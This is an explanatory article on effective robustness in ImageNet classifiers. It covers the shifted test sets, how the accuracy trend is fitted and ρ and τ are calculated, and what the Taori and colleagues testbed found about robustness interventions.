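# Effective robustness: whether any intervention beats the in-distribution accuracy trend

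## Accuracy, robustness and the test sets used to tell them apart

Effective robustness is how far a machine-learning model's accuracy on unfamiliar data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because models that score higher on ordinary images usually score higher on difficult ones too. Researchers often cite a higher score on a difficult test set as evidence that a new method makes image classifiers more robust, when the improvement may show only that the new model is more accurate overall.

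Most of the evidence concerns image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture. A developer trains a classifier on a training set, a large set of images that people have labelled, and then runs it on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test images on which the model's top answer matches the label. Usually the test images come from the same sources as the training images and were selected the same way. Statisticians then say that both sets come from the same distribution, and the score is the model's in-distribution accuracy. A shifted test set is for the same task, but its images were collected differently or look different, and the score on it is the out-of-distribution accuracy.

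The two scores may not be close. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can tell the two apart by the background. This works well on a test set where the photos follow the same pattern, but may fail on a photo of a sea turtle on a beach.

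Distribution shifts can be synthetic or natural. In a synthetic shift, researchers alter existing test images by adding noise or blur, simulating fog or snow, or applying an adversarial attack, which makes small, calculated changes that a person barely notices but that lead the model to a wrong answer. A natural shift uses only unmodified images. Synthetic shifts are easier to work with because the experimenter controls exactly what changes and by how much. But Taori and colleagues concentrated on natural shifts because the variations a classifier encounters in use, such as those in lighting or scene composition, are not controlled in this way.

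### ImageNet and its replication

The relevant test sets all derive from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Researchers who describe a model as "trained on ImageNet" typically mean a smaller dataset, the 2012 edition of a benchmark from an annual competition, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. It has 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers gathered photographs from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm what each one showed. They withheld the labels of the official test images, and most papers report accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000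 images. That validation set is the usual reference test set, the one whose accuracy researchers hold fixed when they compare robustness.

By the late 2010s researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images for years, which might have inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected Flickr photographs from a similar period and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who judged that it showed the category was its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation images, so the researchers could choose ten new images per category whose selection frequencies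 matched those of the originals.

Every model did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the influential network of 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance in the choice of 10,000 images accounts for about one point. Yet the models kept almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

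Each extra point on the original images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old validation images, later models should have gained less and less on fresh images, but they did not. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. They offer a toy model of why the line is so regular, without claiming that it is the true explanation. In it, every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill. A change in the images' difficulty then shifts all the models' scores together, and the old and new scores fall on a line when plotted on a suitably rescaled axis.

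Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder, so they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates to check. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. All three sets had correct labels. Evidently, accuracy can change by about 14 points depending on how images are selected, a detail few users of a benchmark would think to ask about.

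Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then traced much of the drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. The Flickr candidates probably included more doubtful images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so a candidate that scored 75% was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image afresh, the original images averaged 85.2% and those of ImageNetV2 80.7%. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The bias seriously qualifies the size of the drop, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because all models are tested on the same images and the trend line already reflects any extra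 difficulty they share.

### Whether harder images force the drop

If ImageNetV2's images are harder, people might also do worse on them, and we would learn little about machines from the drop in accuracy. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people. Five labellers first trained for the task, which was demanding because 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. They then sorted 2,000 shuffled images, half from each test set, into the categories. About a fifth of ImageNet's validation images have more than one correct label, so an answer counted as right if it matched any of them.

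The models still lost roughly 5 to 8 points on this more lenient count. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model, which was trained on a billion extra images from Instagram, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Each of the five people had scores on the two sets that were within one point of each other, and one person did slightly better on the new images.

The labellers were among the paper's authors, and three of them had annotated these images before, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had never seen the images, and their scores fell by only 0.9 and 0.7 points. Five people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a classifier, in this case a human, can have nearly equal accuracy on both sets. This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding, because a trained person given half a minute may correctly name an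 image that a crowd worker skips over in a grid of 48.

### Four larger shifts

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to change nothing. The makers of the other common test sets changed something on purpose.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to break the link between an object and its usual setting. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app gave each worker a randomly chosen object, one of four rooms to put it in, a rotation and one of three camera angles. The workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have steered them towards typical specimens. They sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept about half; a common fault was photographing a screen instead of the object. Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same categories in ImageNet. Most of this loss disappeared when the team looked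 only at the rooms, rotations and angles that suited the models best, which is good evidence that the random settings caused it. Seven human annotators reached about 95% in a preliminary check.

ObjectNet has its own bias because it contains only indoor objects that a person can pick up and move, as Borji notes in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020). Borji also questioned some of its labels but, according to Taori and colleagues, still found a substantial drop in accuracy after accounting for those labels.

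ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the image. The original ImageNet instructions asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings", but for ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected renditions, mainly from Flickr, using search words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Crowd workers and then graduate students removed the mistakes. The team chose categories that people often depict (strawberries more than radiators) and avoided very similar ones, so that a wrong answer would be a clear error. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of these categories and 36% of the renditions.

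Wang and colleagues used a simpler method to make ImageNet-Sketch. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category's name, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. If a category had fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, which departs slightly from the rule that a natural shift uses unmodified images. AlexNet classified 12% of the sketches correctly.

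ImageNet-A consists of real photographs, but in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) kept only those that ResNet-50 classified wrongly. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife. Removing every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly left 8,925. Limiting how often the same misclassification could recur left 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand. The ImageNet-A images are also hard for other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2%, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. However, because the images were chosen using ResNet-50's errors, the test set is awkward for comparing models weaker than ResNet-50 with stronger ones.

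Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, worked with these same five test sets.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet categories covered | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | A repeat of the original collection, with slightly harder images |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 (of its own 313) | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
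| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Style: art, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Style: black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong |

When a shifted test set covers only some of the categories, Taori and colleagues compute the reference accuracy on only those categories, so that both scores measure accuracy on the same task.

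### Why the shifted score alone misleads

In an example from Taori and colleagues, Model A scores 80% on the reference test set and 75% on a shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is the better choice for classifying the shifted images, but its one-point lead is misleading as evidence of robustness. B's accuracy fell 14 points under the shift and A's fell 5, so B leads only because it started ten points higher.

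Ranking models by the size of the drop does not work either, because the drop can shrink as accuracy rises, even without any intervention aimed at robustness. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a model with 60% on the original images gets about 46% on the new ones, a drop of nearly 14 points, while a model with 80% gets about 69%, a drop of about 11. It is fairer to compare a model with ordinary models of the same reference accuracy. Effective robustness is how far the model's accuracy on the shifted test set is above or below theirs. If the shifted test set in the example were ImageNetV2, ordinary models would get about 69% at A's reference accuracy and about 80% at B's, which is a little beyond the range that Recht and colleagues tested. A would then be some six points above expectation and B four points below it.

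Robustness interventions are changes to a model's training, architecture or data that are meant to help it stay accurate under distribution shift. Some do raise accuracy on shifted test sets. But if an intervention does this only by raising in-distribution accuracy, any other way of reaching the same in-distribution accuracy would work as well, and robustness would hardly be a separate problem. The question is therefore whether any intervention raises shifted accuracy beyond what higher in-distribution accuracy already brings. In 2020, Taori and colleagues examined 204 ImageNet models and found little that did.

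## How effective robustness is calculated

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on the shifted test set with the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy. The first number is measured directly. The second must be estimated, because an ordinary model with exactly the same reference accuracy is seldom available, and most of the difficulties lie in this estimate.

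Taori and colleagues write β(x) for this estimate, meaning the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with reference accuracy x. They define the effective robustness ρ (rho) of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where OOD is short for out-of-distribution and ID for in-distribution.

### Fitting the trend

The calculation starts with a set of baseline models, which are used to fit the accuracy trend. Taori and colleagues used 78 of their 204 models, ranging from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet family. All 78 were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, without any technique aimed at robustness. The other models are excluded from the fit because a successful intervention would otherwise raise the trend line it is compared with.

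The pool should cover a wide range of accuracies. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, added some simple, low-accuracy classifiers to theirs. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, trained networks on random fractions of the training data to get weaker versions, which assumes that a model with less data stays on the trend. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, had checked this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. They trained models on 1% to 80% of the data, tested networks after every pass through the training set, and varied settings such as model size. Each time the models moved along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation in shifted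 accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

Both accuracies must be measured on the same categories. This restriction also applies to the baseline models, so part of its effect on ρ cancels out. When Taori and colleagues redrew their plots using accuracy on all 1,000 categories, the overall pattern stayed the same.

The accuracies then go onto the logit scale, where an accuracy x becomes

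logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 90% becomes 2.20 and 95% becomes 2.94. Going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is therefore a larger gain on this scale than going from 50% to 60%. Logits also have no upper or lower limit, whereas a sloping line through raw percentages eventually leaves the range from 0 to 100. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 would predict a negative accuracy on the new images for a model that scores 15% on the original ones.

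Andreassen and colleagues compared three scales on results for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. R² was 0.984 with raw accuracies, 0.996 with logits and 0.995 with probits. Miller and colleagues prefer the probit, which is similar to the logit but based on the normal distribution, though the choice between the two makes little difference.

On the new scale one fits a straight line to the baseline models by ordinary least squares:

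logit(OOD accuracy) = w · logit(ID accuracy) + b

The slope is w, and b sets the level. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues report w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. A model with 50% on ImageNet has a logit of 0, so its predicted logit on ImageNetV2 is simply b, which corresponds to 38%. In general, undoing the logit gives the prediction as an accuracy:

β(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · logit(x) + b))

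ρ is the measured accuracy under the shift minus β(x), in percentage points. A model on the trend has a ρ of zero, but it can still lose accuracy under the shift. On this fit, such a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet loses 12 points on ImageNetV2.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, although they lie close to the real ImageNetV2 trend. Suppose there are just two baseline models. One scores 60% on the reference test set and 47% on the shifted one, and the other scores 76% and 64%. Their reference logits are 0.405 and 1.153, and their shifted logits are −0.120 and 0.575. Two points determine a line:

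w = (0.575 + 0.120) / (1.153 − 0.405) ≈ 0.93

b = −0.120 − 0.93 × 0.405 ≈ −0.50

Suppose a model trained with a new method scores 70% on the reference test set and 62% on the shifted one. The logit of 70% is 0.847, so the predicted shifted logit is 0.93 × 0.847 − 0.50, or about 0.29. This converts back to an accuracy of 57.2%, so ρ is 62 − 57.2, or about +4.8 points. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would have scored 70% on both sets, for a ρ of +12.8. The new method therefore closes a little over a third of the 12.8-point gap expected at this reference accuracy.

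Whether the method is any use also depends on the model it started from. For this, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness, τ (tau), as the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns a model f into a model f′:

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

If the method started from the 60% model, τ is +15 points and the method helped. If it started from the 76% model, τ is −2 points, and the original model was more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images. ρ is +4.8 points in both cases because it depends only on the final model's accuracies.

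A positive τ is not enough either, because it can come from an ordinary gain in accuracy. For example, replacing the 60% model with the 76% model gives a τ of +17 but a ρ of zero. Taori and colleagues therefore say a useful intervention should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

### How guessing raises the score

Suppose someone takes the 76% model and replaces its answers with random guesses for half of the images in each test set, chosen at random. With 1,000 categories, a guess is almost never right, so both accuracies halve, to 38% and 32%. The model is now worse on both test sets, but the trend predicts only about 28% for a model at 38%. As a result, ρ rises from zero to about +4, nearly as much as the new method achieved, while τ is −32.

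| Change (invented figures) | Accuracies before | Accuracies after | ρ after | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, applied to the 60% model | 60%, 47% | 70%, 62% | +4.8 | +15 |
| New method, applied to the 76% model | 76%, 64% | 70%, 62% | +4.8 | −2 |
| Ordinary gain in accuracy | 60%, 47% | 76%, 64% | 0 | +17 |
| Guessing on half the images | 76%, 64% | 38%, 32% | +4.2 | −32 |

This happens because guessing reduces both accuracies in the same proportion. The 76% model keeps 84% of its reference accuracy under the shift (64/76), and so does the damaged version (32/38). Along the trend, this share falls as models get weaker, to 78% at a reference accuracy of 60% and about 73% at 38%. The damaged model therefore keeps as large a share as a strong model, but β gives the accuracy expected of a weak one. The same guessing would still add about ten points of effective robustness on the straight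 line of Recht and colleagues, so the logit scale is not the cause.

Taori and colleagues introduced τ because an intervention could raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. In their tests, some adversarially trained models had a positive ρ and a negative τ on video frames. But τ is a good check only if the starting model is a fair comparison. Suppose an ordinary model with a reference accuracy of 90% guessed on a fifth of the images. It would score about 72% on the reference set and 66% on the shifted set, which is more than six points above the invented trend. Its τ would be 19 points if the 60% model were the starting model, but negative if the starting model were its own undamaged version.

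Guessing does not change the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy, but this ratio has the opposite fault of rising with the ordinary gain in accuracy that ρ should remove. It rises from 78% to 84% between the two invented baseline models. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), a study of a model trained to match images with captions, reports the ratio alongside ρ.

An effect can be positive on one of these measures and negative on the other, as Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found with small networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories. Fifteen of the networks learned partly by copying another network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on the others. Among these fifteen, networks that stopped training later tended to have a higher ratio of shifted to reference accuracy (a correlation of +0.98). When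 Ponnock measured distance from a fitted trend instead, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85. Longer training raised shifted accuracy, but by less than the trend predicted from the gain in reference accuracy. Ponnock calls the ratio "effective robustness" and notes that this conflicts with the usual definition, so a reader comparing figures across papers should check which measure each one uses.

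### What else moves the number

The range from −0.56 to −0.85 comes from Ponnock's use of three pools of baseline models, all drawn from the same 24 networks. In one comparison, all three pools put a fine-tuned network below one that had copied attention maps, by 0.018, 0.034 or 0.084 probit units. The largest gap is more than four times the smallest. All 24 networks had reference accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, a range that Ponnock acknowledges is too narrow to pin down a trend.

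Even with a good pool, ordinary models do not lie exactly on the line. Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 list includes four ResNet-50s that different groups trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique. Their ρ values are −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. GoogLeNet, an ordinary network from 2014, has a ρ of +1.01. Andreassen and colleagues count anything above one point as high. Few models reach that level on ImageNetV2, but a result just above it may be just the usual scatter.

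Some of this scatter is sampling error, which is about one point either way on ImageNetV2 but nearly three on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test set with only 1,109 video frames. Taori and colleagues draw intervals around each model and separately estimate the uncertainty of the line by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the baseline models. Treating two models' sampling errors as independent is probably too cautious when comparing them, because both are tested on the same images. Ponnock accounts for this by resampling the images and evaluating all the models on each resample.

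Predictions become much less certain outside the range of the baseline models. At 76% on ImageNet, the straight line of Recht and colleagues and the logit fit of Andreassen and colleagues both predict 64% on ImageNetV2, as expected, because both are based on largely the same models. At 38%, the straight line predicts 22% and the logit fit predicts 28%. At 95%, they predict 85% and 90%. Taori and colleagues' hypothetical Model B is four points below the straight line but six points below the logit curve.

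A close fit within the baseline models' accuracy range does not show which curve to trust beyond it. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) fitted two joined straight segments to the ImageNetV2 results and got an R² of 0.997, almost identical to that of a single line on the probit scale. They suspect that the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports relations that stay curved even on the probit scale, in datasets where an incidental feature predicts the label, much as water does for sea turtles. It is therefore worth checking a plot of the baseline models before calculating effective robustness.

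Many papers report one ρ for several shifts together, but they calculate it in different ways. Crabbé and colleagues average each model's accuracy over five shifted test sets and fit a single line to the averages, with w = 0.76 and b = −1.49. For a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet, this predicts an average of 30%, which is what their ordinary ResNet-50 scored. Ponnock fits a separate line for each shift, which allows for different trends, and then averages the model's distances from the lines. Either way, the average doesn't show which shifts a gain comes from. A ρ of +4 over five test sets could mean a gain of four points on each, or twenty points on sketches and none on the others.

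The number of percentage points that corresponds to a given distance in logits depends on the predicted accuracy. The new method in the invented example was 0.20 above the trend in logits, which came to 4.8 points at a predicted accuracy of 57%. The same distance would be 1.6 points at a predicted 90%, and 0.9 points at 95%. A model with a predicted accuracy of 95% also cannot have a ρ above 5. A small ρ in a very accurate model may therefore reflect as large a change in the odds of a correct answer as a big ρ in a mediocre one. Percentage points are easier to understand and show how many more images the model gets right, but the distance in logits is a fairer measure for comparing models of very different accuracy.

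### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

No single straight line fits ImageNet-A on any of these scales. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues filtered the photographs in a way that guarantees ResNet-50 a score close to zero. Weaker networks do about as badly, because an ordinary classifier seldom gets right an image that a stronger one gets wrong. In Taori and colleagues' plot, models with a lower reference accuracy than ResNet-50 lie near 0.5%, the score for guessing at random among the 200 categories. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

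A single line would pass above the models near the bend and below those at either end, giving ordinary models large negative or positive values of ρ. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50's reference accuracy, and compare each model with the line for its own side. The position of the bend reflects the filter rather than robustness. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a stronger network, the bend would presumably be further to the right.

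The predicted accuracy is also less certain where the line is steep. ImageNet has only 10,000 validation images for the 200 categories, so a reference accuracy of about 90% is uncertain by roughly half a point. Where ImageNet-A accuracy rises eight points for every point on ImageNet, the prediction could be off by four points or more, even if the line were known exactly.

Rapid progress on a filtered test set can also be misleading. Taori and colleagues give the example of Swag, a test of commonsense inference that its makers had filtered in a similar way. The best model at publication scored 59%, and two months later the language model BERT scored 86%, slightly above a human expert. The questions had been hard mainly for the kind of model that Swag's makers used to select them. Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of their comparisons because of the filtering. Crabbé and colleagues include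 it in their five-set average, but averaging it with four smoother trends largely hides the bend in ImageNet-A's trend.

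## What the ImageNet testbed found about robustness interventions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, most of them publicly released by other groups, under 213 conditions. This produced about a billion predictions, a hundred times as many as in earlier comparisons, and let them check whether a gain on one shift also appeared on the others.

Besides the 78 standard models that define the trend, the collection includes 86 models with a robustness intervention. Some went through adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to fool the network and teach it to classify them correctly. Others were trained on augmented data, meaning images that had been blurred, restyled, recoloured or pasted together. Another 27 of the 86 have a smoothing filter that makes the output less sensitive to small movements of the object. A separate group of 30 models was trained on much more data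 than the usual 1.2 million images, such as a billion Instagram pictures, Google's in-house JFT collection of 300 million, or the full ImageNet database. The remaining ten models had no intervention and include networks trained on only part of ImageNet.

Most of the test conditions are synthetic. They cover 38 corruptions at five strengths each, images redrawn in other styles, and four adversarial attacks. Seven conditions are natural shifts. Four of them, which Taori and colleagues call dataset shifts, use newly collected images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two are consistency shifts, which test whether a model's answer stays the same from one video frame to the next. The seventh is ImageNet-A.

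### Newly collected images

On the dataset shifts, reference accuracy predicts shifted accuracy very well for the standard models. R² is 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Most robustness interventions leave a model close to this trend. The versions of ResNet-50 make the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in how they were trained and only modestly in architecture.

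| ResNet-50 trained with | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | −0.08 |
| Restyled images only | 60.2% | +1.40 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | +0.53 |
| Full ImageNet (a BiT model) | 80.4% | −0.63 |
| Instagram images | 81.2% | +1.35 |

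CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another, and AugMix applies random combinations of simple edits. DeepAugment randomly distorts the internal workings of a second network, built to reproduce or sharpen pictures, and then passes each image through it. Models trained with any of the three fall within about a percentage point of the trend, as do ordinary ResNet-50s.

The network trained on restyled images has the highest ρ in the table, but that doesn't make it a success. Its ImageNet accuracy is 16 points below the plain ResNet-50's. Its ρ and the logit fit of Andreassen and colleagues imply an accuracy of about 49% on ImageNetV2, against 63% for the plain network, so τ is about −15. This resembles the guessing example, in which a damaged model rose above the trend.

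Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the clearest positive values of ρ on ImageNetV2 come from models trained on extra data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories has a ρ of 2.1, several ResNeXt networks trained on Instagram pictures have about 1.5, and EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), trained partly on JFT images labelled by an earlier model, has 1.1. But the number of extra images evidently doesn't determine ρ alone. A ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT collection has a ρ of −0.23, and all five BiT models, which Google trained on the full ImageNet, are 0.3 to 1.4 points below the trend.

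Even a ρ of 2.1 may make little practical difference. The same calculation puts that ResNet-152 at about 66% on ImageNetV2, while the testbed's two ordinary ResNet-152s come out at 66% and 67%. Pretraining on Instagram data brought a more useful gain. An ordinary ResNeXt-101 would score about 68% on ImageNetV2, and one of the same size with Instagram pretraining would score about 74%. The trend predicts roughly four of those six points from better ImageNet accuracy, and the other two are gains beyond the trend.

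These gains are small given nearly a thousand times as much data. In the best case that Taori and colleagues report, EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 that the trend predicts.

The YTBB-Robust frames are a partial exception. ResNet-50s trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3 there, and those trained on a mixture of noise, contrast changes, motion blur and compression had 4.8 and 5.0. Video frames are often blurred or compressed, which might explain the benefit, but Taori and colleagues did not establish the cause or find the same gains consistently on other shifts. In August 2021 they also corrected a bug that had made some models' YTBB-Robust scores erratic, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

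### Neighbouring video frames

For the consistency shifts, the reference accuracy is a model's accuracy on one chosen frame per video clip, the anchor frame. The shifted accuracy uses up to 20 neighbouring frames that reviewers had marked as similar to the anchor, and a model fails the clip if it misclassifies any of them. This resembles an adversarial attack, except that the small changes come from a moving camera or object.

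Adversarially trained models beat the trend on average, with a mean ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues give an average τ only for the models built on ResNet-50, and it is negative on both datasets, at −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

The two results are compatible because adversarial training makes a network's answers steadier from frame to frame but also makes the network worse at recognising the anchor frame. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s have an average ρ of 4.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies close to the trend, the loss of anchor accuracy would by itself have lowered their worst-frame accuracy by about 13 points. The added steadiness recovered about four of these, which leaves them 8.5 points below the ordinary ResNet-50.

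The positive ρ is evidence about stability, and it might matter to someone who can get that stability without losing ordinary accuracy, but it is a poor reason to deploy an adversarially trained model on video. The accuracy loss has persisted since 2020, and *VanillaBench* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to measuring it. In the 2020 testbed, EfficientNet-L2 was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with a substantial ρ on both video sets, at 2.4 and 7.4 points.

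### Synthetic robustness as a guide to natural robustness

Many interventions that have little effect on ImageNetV2 do work on the altered images they were designed for. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has a ρ of 14.2 on a standard set of image corruptions, against −0.08 on ImageNetV2. To test whether this pattern was general, Taori and colleagues correlated the non-standard models' robustness to synthetic changes with their ρ on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in ρ on ImageNetV2.

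These two figures should be read with some caution, because few models have a ρ more than 1.5 percentage points from zero on ImageNetV2 and some of that variation is noise, which left little for any measure to predict. A NeurIPS referee for Taori and colleagues' paper wanted ObjectNet as the lead example, at first because Engstrom and colleagues had traced most of the ImageNetV2 drop to subtle effects of the replication process. The human results of Shankar and colleagues made the referee less concerned about this, but the referee still preferred ObjectNet. The correlations on ObjectNet are no better, at −0.01 and −0.26. They are higher for single video frames, where robustness to corruptions has a correlation of 0.61 with ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on YTBB-Robust. Resistance to adversarial attacks also predicts ρ well on the consistency shifts (0.84 and 0.70), as one would expect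 because the two tests are similar.

Robustness to some individual corruptions correlates more strongly with effective robustness (ρ) than average robustness across all corruptions does. Robustness to changes in brightness, for example, has a correlation of 0.56 with ρ on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness has a ρ of −0.28, so developers can't rely on this correlation to improve effective robustness.

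Colour saturation is a similar case. Gu, Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that robustness on video was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues attribute much of that correlation to overall accuracy, which raises both scores. Their saturation-trained network loses 1 point when the colours change, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but 18 points across video frames, compared with 19.

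### Removing training data

Removing training data did not lower ρ, although adding data sometimes raises it. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the images in each ImageNet category. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the trend. The same thing happened when they cut the number of categories from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125 and tested every network on the 125 shared categories.

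A random half of ImageNet contains the same kinds of picture as the whole, only fewer of them. The experiment therefore suggests that more of the same data improves ordinary accuracy, but that a training set must differ from ImageNet in more than size to raise a model above the trend. Taori and colleagues mention greater variety and better labels as possibilities. They also point out that extra data might begin to affect ρ only once a model has nearly exhausted what it can gain on the original distribution. The experiment could not rule this out because it only made ImageNet smaller.

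### Renditions, where interventions did help

Results differed on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. Models trained on extra data again did best, with ρ as high as 29.1, but several trained on the full ImageNet or on 100 million Flickr pictures had a ρ near or below zero. The Instagram and JFT collections may contain many renditions, which would make ImageNet-R less of a shift for models trained on them.

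That explanation doesn't apply to models trained only on ImageNet, some of which also rose far above the trend. DeepAugment with AugMix reached a ρ of 11.2 on a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on a ResNet-50. The highest ρ among these models, 22.7, came from combining adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal representation of the image. This model also had a positive τ of 5.7, unlike the adversarially trained ResNet-50s on video. AdvProp, which uses adversarial images as additional training examples, gave the highest ImageNet-R accuracy of any model without extra data, 57.8%, with a ρ of 7.5.

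These effects are large by the testbed's standards, but they are specific to the shift, since DeepAugment brought no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

### The exchange with Hendrycks and colleagues

An early version of the testbed appeared in 2019 as *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*, with results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues took from it the hypothesis that synthetic interventions do not help on natural shifts, and looked for counterexamples. They introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment for this purpose, and also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The table converts the error rates in their paper into accuracies.

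| Model | Ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R categories | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 41.3% |
| with full-ImageNet pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% | 45.2% |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 48.3% |
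| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 45.7% |

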